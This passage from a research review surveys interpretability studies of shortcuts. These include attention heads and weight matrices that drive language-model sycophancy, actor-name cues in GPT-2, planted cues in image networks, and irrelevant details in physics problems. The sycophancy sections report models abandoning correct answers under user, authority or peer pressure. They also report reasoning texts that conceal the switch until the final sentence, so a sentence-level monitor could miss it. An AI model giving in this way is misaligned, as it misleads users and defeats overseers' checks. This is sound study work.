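- In a conversation where the model first answered correctly and the user then proposed another answer, the correlation was 0.73.
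- When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, it was 0.86. For hydrogen, the description was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

In each setting, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before. The result with descriptions is also evidence against simple copying of a repeated token. None of Llama's ten opinion heads met the usual criteria for an induction head, which is a head that continues repeated sequences.

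### Doubt without an alternative answer

Users often object without proposing another answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced the user's rival answer with "Are you sure?", Llama abandoned a correct answer on 38.6% of questions. Mistral did so on 10.7%, and Gemma on only 0.8%, too few cases to analyze its attention heads.

In Llama, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Some of the new heads had worked against agreement in that earlier setting. Probes showed that several of them encoded the model's original correct answer after the user expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, allowing another to replace it. The patching shows that the heads contribute to the change, but the evidence for suppression comes mainly from the probes.

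*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of doubt in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After the user objected, Gemma changed 40.7% of its correct answers to incorrect ones, and Llama changed 51.7%.

Linear probes distinguished sycophantic from steadfast cases almost perfectly. In Gemma, accuracy reached 99.6% in the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% in the MLPs around layer 10. However, a sycophantic reply can open with "You are absolutely correct to question me" and a steadfast one with "I understand your doubt". If the probes used activations from the replies, they could have succeeded by detecting this difference in style. The high accuracy in early layers makes this explanation more plausible.

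The researchers therefore tested whether the directions found by the probes could change the behaviour. They added a multiple of each direction $w$ to the corresponding state $h$ as the model ran:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is a scale factor and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the state away from sycophancy. Applied to selected attention heads in the middle layers, this reduced the rate of wrong reversals from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. In the MLPs and the residual stream, the probes' directions did no better than random directions applied to the heads or MLPs of Llama, which gave rates of 42.7% and 44.7%. In Gemma they did not reduce reversals at all. A near-perfect probe had found a place where the information was present but where changing it did little good.

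The 32 heads with the most accurate probes also attended more to the user's objection and to the model's own apology than the 32 heads with the least accurate probes. This fits Chen and colleagues' result, since a head could attend to the objection and then suppress the first answer. But attention patterns do not establish that any head does so, and the two studies used different models.

A model therefore uses partly different components when it agrees with a user's stated answer and when it backs down because the user doubts its own answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. A location identified for "sycophancy" in general probably combines the locations of several behaviors.

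### Pressure from other models

Language models increasingly read one another's answers, so the mistaken user may be another model. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly with a probability above 0.8. Three other models then argued for the same wrong answer. Llama switched to that answer on 75.75% of questions when the arguments appeared in the user's message, and on about 98% when the same text appeared as Llama's own earlier replies or as the output of a software tool.

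A single user who forcefully asserted the wrong answer changed 44.0% of answers. Unlabelled arguments from three "perspectives" changed only 35.75%, but adding a closing line saying that all three agreed raised this to 81.00%, so the claim of consensus mattered more than the arguments. Padding the single user's message to the length of the three arguments made almost no difference (45.5%).

Patching states from the plain question had no effect at layers 10 to 12. It closed about 38% of the gap in the correct answer's probability at layer 14, about 87% at layer 16, and about 97% from layer 18 onward. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the corruption happens between layers 14 and 18. Patching the attention outputs in these layers changed the answer, but patching the MLP outputs in any of them had no detectable effect.

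The band overlaps with the layers where Chen and colleagues found that the opinion arrives and the answer forms. Kumarappan and Mujoo did not do a label-swapped run, so they cannot tell these two steps apart, and some of the effect at layers 17 and 18 probably comes from ordinary answer retrieval. Their effect starts at layer 14 rather than 12, possibly because they used probabilities. If the wrong answer leads by 6 logits, closing the gap by 1 raises the correct answer's probability only from about 0.2% to 0.7%.

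The two studies reach conflicting conclusions about what the pressure does. Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that it suppresses the features of correct reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to split a state into many features, only a few of them active at once. When they reset the 100 most changed features at layer 19 to their normal values, the wrong answer's probability fell by 21.9 points. It fell by 15.6 points when they reset only the features that had weakened, and barely fell when they reset only those that had strengthened.

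But the correct answer gained only 3.5 points, and the rest went to the other wrong options. If the weakened features had carried the reasoning behind the correct answer, restoring them should have helped that answer more. Layer 19 also comes after the answer has formed, so the weakened features may be a result of the change. Chen and colleagues' account, in which heads add a reference to the user's option, is better supported when the user states an opinion. When the user only expresses doubt, their own results suggest suppression.

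*Not Just RLHF* reports that models can be sycophantic even without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to which many researchers attribute sycophancy. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions in four model families and under three kinds of pressure. The base models gave in at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For example, when the wrong arguments appeared as the model's own replies, Qwen's base model gave in on 92.0% of questions and the tuned version on 37.9%.

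Chen and colleagues also found the mechanism in a base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning. But tuning seemed to strengthen the early heads. The ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The late heads hardly changed. Choosing heads for their strength in the tuned model exaggerates such a difference, but a regression over all early heads also gave a slope above 1 (1.33).

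These results can both be true because one measures how often a model gives in to a group, and the other measures how much of a single opinion's effect passes through particular heads. Both suggest that the tendency to follow an asserted answer starts in pretraining, where a statement in the text is often good evidence about what comes next. They don't show whether later training increases or reduces this tendency overall, which may depend on the model and the kind of pressure.

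### Whether the model registers the error

A model that agrees with a mistaken user might have failed to detect the error, or it might represent the error internally and agree anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation, based on experiments with twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey ranked every attention head by how much its output differed between prompts where the user gave a wrong opinion and prompts where the user gave a correct one. He also ranked the heads using true and false statements with no user involved. In a model with $N$ heads, he compared the top $\sqrt{N}$ of each ranking. By chance, the two lists would share about one head, but they shared 40–87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B they shared 13 of 15. The overlap stayed at 13 when he replaced the true and false statements with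 another task that required judging correctness, and fell to 5 when he used a task that did not.

Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). Accuracy also stayed the same in Qwen3-8B, but it was 50%, which is chance on a true-or-false test, so this is only weak evidence that the model could still judge facts.

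Removing heads reduced sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' study but increased agreement in Pandey's, because the two studies chose the heads differently. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry the opinion, so removing them takes away the pressure to agree. Both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion and differ only in whether it is correct, so his method picks out heads that respond to the error, and removing them takes away something that resists that pressure. Both kinds of head can exist in one model. Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it is harder to accept, because agreement rose when he removed them.

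The evidence for "agree anyway" is also less direct than the title suggests. The shared heads were identified from averages over prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion. Gemma-2-2B did not agree with the user on most of these prompts, and those cases could account for much of the average signal. A stronger test would check whether the error signal is as strong when the model agrees with the user as when it does not.

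Genadi and colleagues found less overlap between truthfulness and resistance to users. Only 32% of the top 32 heads for each were shared, and the directions within the heads were slightly opposed, with a mean cosine of −0.22. Steering along the truthful direction improved accuracy without reducing reversals. However, they studied users' doubt rather than stated opinions, and these involve different heads in Llama, so the two results may describe different behaviours.

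Pandey's comparison of two 70-billion-parameter models suggests that training can change the behaviour without removing the heads. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share a base model but differ in later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Deleting the sycophancy direction from the residual stream increased agreement by 27 points in the newer model and by 10.5 points in the older one. But at this size, ablating the shared heads no longer showed that they were necessary, probably because other components can perform the same function.

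### A single matrix

The most localised account so far concerns an MLP. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, reports that one MLP weight matrix mediates sycophancy in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where each part detects one input direction $v_i$ and writes one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Noël weakened the strongest parts of the chosen matrix, and sycophancy fell by 31 to 77 points. Strengthening them raised it by 18 points on inputs that were otherwise neutral. In the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, the behaviour was spread over many parts and the edit failed.

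This can be compatible with a route through attention heads. The edited matrix acts at every token position, so it could change how the model represents the user's sentence before any head processes it, or how later layers use the user's opinion after the heads pass it on. Either change could keep the opinion from affecting the answer. The claim would conflict with Kumarappan and Mujoo's results if the matrix in Llama-3.1-8B lay between layers 14 and 18, where they found no effect from MLPs.

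A large effect from editing one matrix also does not show that sycophancy originates in that matrix. The matrix's strongest parts probably serve many purposes, and *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, a companion paper by Noël that turns the finding into a way to edit weights without training, reports that strong compression harms other capabilities. Damage alone can reduce measured sycophancy. A model that guesses between two answers agrees with the user 50% of the time, so its agreement rate can fall by up to 50 points with no gain in truthfulness. The largest falls that Noël reports exceed 50 points, but the smaller ones should be checked against accuracy.

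*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that there is a single bottleneck. It identifies directions in the internal states that correspond to different forms of sycophancy. Adding eight such directions to neutral states reproduced 86% of the behavioural shift for one form and 98% for another. Removing the directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. The directions were therefore sufficient to produce sycophancy but not necessary for it, which would be expected if the network holds several copies of the signal. Noël's edits may still work, because changing the weights could affect all the copies at once, but this needs testing in the same models.

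### Agreement that builds up during reasoning

In all these experiments on layers, the model answered directly or after a short exchange. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before answering. As each new token passes through all the layers, attention heads can attend again to the user's opinion and to everything the model has written since. An early concession to the user can therefore influence later sentences.

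Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared direct answers with reasoned ones in six models. Either the user or "a Stanford professor" suggested a wrong answer. For questions with an objectively correct answer, the table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that the models changed to the suggested one.

| Model | User, direct | User, reasoned | Professor, direct | Professor, reasoned |
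|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became more sycophantic. The professor had a much stronger effect than the user on direct answers from four of the six models, which is further evidence that models respond to authority. All six models are now old, and the results may not apply to newer models trained extensively to reason.

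Feng and colleagues then looked inside the three open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with the tuned lens. At each layer they measured

$$\Delta L = \mathrm{logit}(t_u) - \mathrm{logit}(t_s),$$

where $t_u$ is the answer that the model gives without the suggestion and $t_s$ is the suggested answer. A negative value means that the state favours agreement.

They first took this reading at the first output token, before the model had written anything. In Qwen, $\Delta L$ stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and changed only in the later ones, much as it did in the experiments with direct answers. When the prompt contained a suggestion, the final layer already favoured agreement, but less strongly if the prompt also asked for reasoning. The instruction to reason might itself reduce sycophancy. Or the model might only have been about to write a sentence instead of an answer, so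 that neither answer token had much support yet.

Next they divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal segments and repeated the measurement along the way. When the model was sycophantic both with and without reasoning, the preference for the suggested answer grew as the text went on. When only the reasoned answer was sycophantic, the state initially favoured the original answer and gradually shifted towards the suggested one. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic direct answer, the state shifted towards the original answer.

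Some of this arises because the researchers grouped the chains by final answer, so each curve had to end on its group's side. The starting points are more informative, because some chains that ended in agreement began with a state that favoured the original answer. Feng and colleagues conclude that the prompt does not determine the outcome. A direct test would be to predict the final answer from the state before the first sentence and measure how much later states improve the prediction. Showing that the drift causes the final answer would also require patching states partway through the reasoning.

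The written reasoning is a poor guide to these changes. When reasoning corrected the model, the text most often did not mention the user's suggestion. When the model ended up agreeing with the user on an objective question, the text most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one in the conclusion. Checking each sentence for sycophancy could therefore find nothing wrong until the last one. The abrupt switch resembles the model's behaviour without reasoning, and it may come from the same opinion heads attending to the user's sentence again as the model writes its answer. Ablating those heads only at the final answer, while leaving the reasoning unchanged, would test this.

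## Planted cues in text and image classifiers

Researchers can plant a cue in the training data of a smaller network than Llama, so they know what the shortcut is, how often it occurred and which answer it predicted. They can also train the same network again on data in which the cue predicts nothing. Apart from random variation between training runs, any difference between the two networks is due to the cue. Llama's tendency to agree with mistaken users cannot be studied this way, because it comes from training data that researchers cannot fully inspect, and they cannot train a second Llama that lacks only this tendency.

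A planted cue also makes testing easier. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), the experimenters drew a three-pixel line in the upper left corner of 30% of the training pictures, red for one class and blue for the other. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One test set had lines in the same colours as in training, one had the colours swapped, and one had no lines. A network that ignores the line does equally well on all three. If a network relies on the line, its score on the set without lines is a baseline for measuring how much the cue helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong.

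### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues applied this idea to text in ActorCorr, the design behind the results on GPT-2 and film reviews mentioned earlier. Actors' names suit this purpose because an experimenter can swap one for another without changing the reviewer's opinion.

The paper reports that accuracy fell by 33 points when the name contradicted the review. GPT-2 learned the shortcut from few examples. In one setting, the cue appeared in 72 of 24,862 reviews, or about 0.3%, which the paper misstates as 0.03%.

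The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible, which form a two-stage circuit. The MLP in the first layer adds information to the vector at the name's position that later layers can use. Three attention heads in the last two layers (10.6, 10.10 and 11.2) then turn this information into a label. The name is therefore in a usable form almost from the start, but these heads don't act on it until relative depths of 0.83 and 0.92.

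Eshuijs and colleagues describe the heads as making premature decisions because they push the model towards a label without using the whole review, although the heads act about as late in the network as they can.

The circuit reproduced 57% and 69% of the name's effect in the two cases measured, so the rest of the effect passes through other parts of the network. The exact heads also varied when the researchers retrained the model, so "head 11.2" identifies a component of one trained network rather than of GPT-2 in general. Rarer cues involved more components, so a shortcut that a model learns from a few scattered examples may be harder to locate than one that an experimenter planted in many examples.

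### Tracing a head's decision back to a word

The researchers knew which names they had planted. To find shortcuts without that knowledge, they developed Head-based Token Attribution, which traces the label signal in an attention head back to the input tokens. It relies on the fact that a head's output at the answer position is a sum with one term for each token it attends to. In outline, token $j$ contributes

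$$s_j = a_j\,(u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}})^{\top} W x_j$$

to the difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits. Here $x_j$ is the state at that token, $a_j$ is the attention the head pays to it, $W$ is the head's fixed matrix for turning a state into an output, and $u_{\text{pos}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ are the directions that the unembedding reads as the two labels. (This leaves out layer normalisation.) If a single name has a large score in a head that strongly affects the label, the name is a likely shortcut.

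These scores are more informative than attention alone. A head may attend almost entirely to a comma, but the comma's score is zero if the output from it has no component along the label direction. A high score at a name's position shows that the label signal came from that position, but not necessarily from the name itself, because the state there in a late layer can also contain information about the words before it.

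When the researchers switched off the shortcut heads, the accuracy loss from a contradicting name fell from about 30 points to about 6. This is a reduction of about 80%, although the circuit accounts for at most 69% of the name's effect. The two figures are compatible because accuracy measures only whether each review is classified correctly, and removing most of the name's effect can be enough to correct many of the misclassified reviews.

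### Names that compete with descriptions

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied a name shortcut in a deeper network, Laya, and compared Laya with a sibling trained to resist the shortcut. Laya has 421 million parameters and 28 layers. Its input contains a text, a question about the text and several possible answers, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each answer, and the model gives one score at each marker. Laya is an encoder, so its tokens can attend to text on both sides, whereas tokens in GPT-2 can attend only to earlier text.

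An option's description defines its meaning, so a model that follows the option's name instead is using a shortcut. To separate the two, Khan and colleagues moved every name to the next option's description. For example, if a customer complains about an invoice, the correct answer is now "other", because that name precedes the description of billing problems, while "billing" precedes the description of technical faults.

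On 951 such questions, the released model followed the name 52.7% of the time, and a version that the researchers fine-tuned on their own data did so 58.8% of the time. They trained the sibling model on the same data plus altered copies, in which the names were random strings or belonged to the wrong description. It followed the name only 10.9% of the time, and its accuracy with the original names was about the same as that of the ordinary fine-tuned model (87.5% against 86.4%). Adding only the copies with random strings barely helped, so the sibling model needed examples in which the name was wrong.

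Khan and colleagues used attention knockout to find where the name takes effect. This method stops chosen tokens from attending to other chosen tokens in a few layers and leaves all other connections in place. The table shows, for two of the models, the percentage of 320 sampled questions on which the model followed the misplaced name.

| Connection blocked in layers 14 to 17 | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Sibling trained with altered names |
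|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| Marker to its option's name | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Marker to its option's description | 86.2 | 55.9 |

Blocking the connection to the name hardly changed the ordinary model's accuracy with the original names (90.0%, compared with 90.3% without the block), because the descriptions were enough to answer correctly. In the same layers, blocking the markers' connections to the question, the text or the other options had little effect on the shortcut.

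Patching gives nearly the same location. Khan and colleagues copied states from a run with the original names into a run with misplaced names. On the two sets of options they used to choose components, copying the states at the names recovered 90% of the gap at layer 15, but only 56% at layer 16 and 17% at layer 20. Copying the states at the markers recovered 41% at layer 15 and 90% at layer 16. By layer 16, most of the needed information had already moved from the names to the markers, so correcting the names had less effect.

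Layers 14 to 17 lie at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.61, much earlier than GPT-2's heads, which act in that model's last two layers. Khan and colleagues had expected information to pass from the names to the markers in the first third of the network. They wrote down beforehand that blocking this connection in layers 0 to 7 would reduce the shortcut by at least 15 points, but the reduction was at most 0.6 points.

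A probe would have supported their mistaken prediction, because it could identify the name from the marker's state with at least 90% accuracy as early as layer 0. But blocking the early layers shows that the shortcut did not depend on reading the name in those layers.

Laya's heads also differ from those in GPT-2. Removing any one of its 448 heads reduced the shortcut by at most 8.8 points, and the ten most important heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect. Removing the top 80 lowered the shortcut rate from 75.0% to 29.4% on the options kept for testing, but accuracy with the original names fell from 90.3% to 41.9%. Cutting one kind of connection was far more precise than removing the heads that use it, because those heads also have other functions.

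### A shortcut outvoted

When Khan and colleagues hid the descriptions from the sibling's markers (last row of the table), the sibling followed the misplaced names on 55.9% of questions, close to the rate of the models without special training. They conclude that the sibling still reads the names after training, but that the signal from the descriptions outweighs them.

The result clearly shows that the sibling can still use names. It is weaker evidence that names and descriptions compete whenever both are available, because a model that used names only when it had no usable description would produce the same result. But in the second row, blocking the names while leaving the descriptions in place lowered the sibling's shortcut rate from 11.2% to 4.7%, so the names still had some influence in ordinary use.

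The change that protects the sibling model from the shortcut is also hard to assign to particular layers. Copying the sibling's weights in layers 0 to 13 into the ordinary model gave 66% of the full reduction in the shortcut, and copying layers 14 to 27 gave 65%. In a second pair of models, trained without two of the four sets of options, the same two copies gave 21% and 45%. The shortcut enters the decision in a narrow band of layers, but training can weaken it by changing layers within that band or on either side of it.

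Fine-tuning can also create a shortcut while leaving the relevant knowledge in place. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, studied BERT, an older encoder, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained model showed no sign of the shortcuts they looked for, which use sentence structure in place of meaning. The shortcuts emerged during fine-tuning, and certain layers nearer the output contributed more to them. Probes of the model that relied on these shortcuts still found information relevant to the task.

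### Attention to a cue is not enough

The question of where a cue takes effect also applies to image networks. A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. We can therefore see which patches a head attends to, but we can't tell from attention alone whether the answer depends on them.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined a head in layer 8 of a 12-layer vision transformer that often attended to text in the corner of chest X-rays. In 123 of 200 images, it gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the central region. The researchers confirmed that the text attracts the head's attention by painting over the text with texture from the surrounding image. Attention to the lungs then rose by an average factor of 1.52 in these 123 images but barely changed in the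 others (a factor of 0.99).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the head in a model trained to diagnose chest conditions. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head attended to the corner and in 5.2% of the others. Switching off three such heads changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7% of those images, respectively. They conclude that the network holds the signal from the text in many components, so removing three of them is not enough.

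That is possible, but the same result would follow if the diagnoses did not depend on the text, so the head's attention pattern is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be to paint over the text and check whether the diagnosis changes. If the researchers had trained the classifier on images with planted text, they could first have confirmed that it used the text and then looked for the heads responsible.

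Khan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Laya. Across groups of four layers, the markers' attention to the names correlated fairly well with the effect of blocking that attention (a rank correlation of 0.73, though the groups overlapped). Across individual heads, attention to the name did not correlate with the effect of removing the head (0.01).

### Counterfactual training

Patching and ablation act on a network that has already been trained. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) instead trained different parts of a network on different data. They asked how much of the damage from a shortcut would disappear if certain layers had never learned from data in which the cue predicted the answer.

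They used three image collections:

- In CIFAR-10, they blended a handwritten digit into the upper left corner of each picture, with the digit indicating the class.
- In Waterbirds, the background indicated the kind of bird.
- In CelebA, which consists of photographs of celebrities, the person's gender indicated whether their hair was blond.

The "clean" version of each dataset still contained the cue, but the cue did not predict the class. Clean CIFAR-10 images, for example, had random digits. Networks trained on either version therefore saw digits, but only the cue-trained networks could learn to predict the class from them. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with versions in which the cue always indicated the correct class.

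They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks. VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T are convolutional networks, which extract features by applying small filters across an image, and DeiT-Ti is a vision transformer. Block 0 is the first convolutional layer, blocks 1 to 4 cover the layers in between, and block 5 is the final linear layer, which turns features into class scores.

Suppose we want to know what would happen if block 3 had learned only from clean data while the other blocks had learned from data with the cue. Training a clean network and a cue-trained one separately and then exchanging their blocks could give misleading results, because blocks that developed apart may not fit together. Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid this by training two networks side by side:

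1. Start both networks from identical weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and make a second version of it with the predictive cue.
3. Update the first network on the clean batch and the second on the batch with the cue.
4. Overwrite block 3 of the second network with block 3 of the first.
5. Repeat with new batches until training ends.

Block 3 of the second network then comes entirely from clean training, while the other blocks have trained on data with the cue throughout and adapted gradually to block 3. All blocks have had the same number of updates with the same settings. The researchers can also reverse the roles, taking block 3 from a cue-trained network and training the other blocks on clean data.

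They tested every network on clean images. Let $E_{\text{cue}}$ be the error rate of a network trained entirely with the cue and $E_{\text{clean}}$ that of one trained entirely without it. For a group of blocks $B$, they define two quantities, here as shares of the total damage:

$$\text{encoding}(B) = \frac{E_{\text{cue}} - E(B\ \text{clean, rest cue})}{E_{\text{cue}} - E_{\text{clean}}},$$

$$\text{forgetting}(B) = \frac{E(B\ \text{cue, rest clean}) - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{cue}} - E_{\text{clean}}}.$$

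Encoding is the share of the damage that disappears when $B$ learns from clean data while the rest of the network learns from the cue. Forgetting is the share that remains when only $B$ has learned from the cue and the rest of the network has had the chance to repair the damage.

### Results for single blocks

The more visible planted digits raised ResNet-18's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images from 4.3% to 25.3% and VGG-11's from 7.2% to 52.4%.

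No single block accounted for this. Block 4 had the largest encoding share in ResNet-18, at 66.0%, so keeping it clean would cut the error rate from 25.3% to about 11%, still more than twice the clean rate. The six blocks' encoding shares add up to about 144%, while their forgetting shares add up to about 11%. One cue-trained block does little harm because the other five can adjust to it.

In VGG-11 trained on CelebA, keeping block 4 clean raised the error rate from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block passed the cue on poorly, so the other blocks corrupted the useful features by mixing the cue with them. Whatever the cause, the effect of one block evidently depends on how the others respond.

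### Results across depth

To account for this, the researchers added blocks to $B$ one at a time, starting with block 0, and recorded how much each addition increased encoding or forgetting. The table shows these increases as percentages for DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18, with the early blocks combined. Rows may not sum to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Cue and network | Encoding, blocks 0–2 | Encoding, block 3 | Encoding, block 4 | Encoding, block 5 | Forgetting, blocks 0–3 | Forgetting, block 4 | Forgetting, block 5 |
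|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, DeiT-Ti | 80.9 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| Digit, ResNet-18 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Background, DeiT-Ti | 50.6 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
| Background, ResNet-18 | 37.3 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Gender, DeiT-Ti | 15.8 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 84.7 |
| Gender, ResNet-18 | 6.7 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

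Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the useful ones. The claim about deep layers holds in all twelve combinations of cue and network, with 67–88% of forgetting in block 5 and most of the rest in block 4. The claim about shallow layers is too general, because blocks 0 to 2 account for at least half of the encoding only in DeiT-Ti with digit or background cues. On CelebA, about 60% of the encoding is in block 4 in all four networks.

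The kind of cue may explain this, since an early layer can detect a digit in a fixed corner, but a network needs more processing to recognise a person's gender from a photograph. The image collection explained 45.7% of the variation in where encoding occurred, and the architecture another 26.3%. The kind of cue also mattered in an earlier paper, Tsoy and Konstantinov's *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (2025), where a patch on every image of a class affected deeper layers more than a patch on only some of them.

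Where a network encodes the cue also depends on its starting weights. The table covers networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then fine-tuned. For the more visible digits, block 0's share of the encoding was 1.1% in the fine-tuned DeiT-Ti and 23.7% in a DeiT-Ti trained from scratch. For fainter digits, its share in the network trained from scratch was 75.3%. The location of the encoding therefore varies even within one architecture and one kind of cue.

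### What the last layer forgets

Block 5 is the final layer, a linear map from features to class scores, so it cannot erase features from earlier layers. Its large forgetting share is the part of the damage that disappears if it learns from clean data while the earlier blocks learn from the cue. For ResNet-18 with digits, this would lower the error rate from 25.3% to about 9%. Most of the useful features must therefore still have been present, but the final layer gave them too little weight.

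This fits *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which found that networks that rely heavily on a spurious feature still learn the useful features well. The 11–30% of forgetting in block 4 is closer to an actual loss, because even a final layer trained on clean data could not make up for it. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) likewise reports that features from earlier layers are often much more useful than those from the last layer when the test data differ from the training data.

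The final layer also contributes almost nothing to encoding the cue when it is a digit or a background. Tsoy and Konstantinov checked this with ResNet-18 by training only the final layer on images with digits, on top of clean earlier blocks. On test images where the digit always gave the right answer, the error rate was 4.2%, the same as for a fully clean network, compared with 0.3% for a network trained with the cue throughout. Using the digit would have reduced the error, but the features from the clean blocks did not allow the final layer to do so.

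However, a clean final layer does not protect the network if the earlier blocks learn from the cue beneath it. When ResNet-18's final layer came from clean training and the first five blocks learned from the cue, only 2.7% of the damage disappeared, compared with 76.1% in the table. The two results differ in which part adapts to the other. A final layer that learns from clean data on top of cue-trained features can pick out the useful ones. But earlier blocks that learn from the cue beneath a clean final layer can learn to turn the digit into features that this layer already maps to a class.

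### Early storage and late failure

In both GPT-2 and the image networks, a cue can enter the features well before the layer where the answer goes wrong. GPT-2's first MLP enriches the representation of an actor's name, and attention heads in the last two layers turn it into a label. DeiT-Ti encodes a digit mostly in its first three blocks, and its final layer then gives little weight to the features that show what is in the picture. Searching only the late layers would therefore miss where the shortcut begins.

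The late layers fail in different ways, though. GPT-2's heads carry a signal from the name, so switching them off removes much of the error. The image networks' final layer fails mainly by giving too little weight to the right features. It has no shortcut component to remove, and deleting the whole layer would also delete the answer.

This contrast comes partly from the methods. Path patching identifies the components that pass on the name's signal in a finished network. Counterfactual training tests which layers had to learn from the cue for the damage to occur. Patching the final layer's input in an image network would also restore the right answer, because everything passes through it. GPT-2's late heads, in turn, might not matter under counterfactual training if other heads could learn to do the same thing with the enriched name. Training GPT-2 on ActorCorr with selected layers kept clean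 would show whether the layers that carry the shortcut are the ones that had to learn it.

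## Irrelevant numbers and rewordings in physics and mathematics problems

In physics and mathematics problems, researchers can use the equations to show that a detail in the text has no effect on the answer. They then know that a model should ignore that detail, just as they do when they plant a cue in training data, but without any special training.

Irrelevant details still mislead recent models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. Changes of form affect some models much more than others. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), 13 transformations of the text of competition problems lowered accuracy by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4,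 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. The studies of which layers are responsible used smaller, open models.

### Families of four prompts

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) introduced a benchmark called DECOY. In one of its problems, an object has a mass of 2.0 kg and a speed of 6.0 m/s, the laboratory has a floor area of 10 m², and the task is to find the object's kinetic energy. The answer is ½mv², or 36 J. Three other versions change only the floor area, to 20, 40 and 80 m², and the four prompts form a family.

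Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers 36.0 J on all four prompts, but the log-probability it assigns to the correct answer is 1.03 nats (natural-log units) lower on the last prompt than on the first. The floor area has therefore made the correct answer about 2.8 times less probable ($e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$).

For each family, a computer algebra program proves that the detail cannot affect the answer. It solves the governing equation for the requested quantity and lists the variables that remain. If floor area is not among them, changing it cannot change the answer. The program also evaluates the expression to check the stated answer. The proof does not show whether the details also seem irrelevant to a reader, and physicists have not yet checked this.

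The 155 families are of three kinds:

- In 35, the prompts vary an irrelevant quantity such as the floor area.
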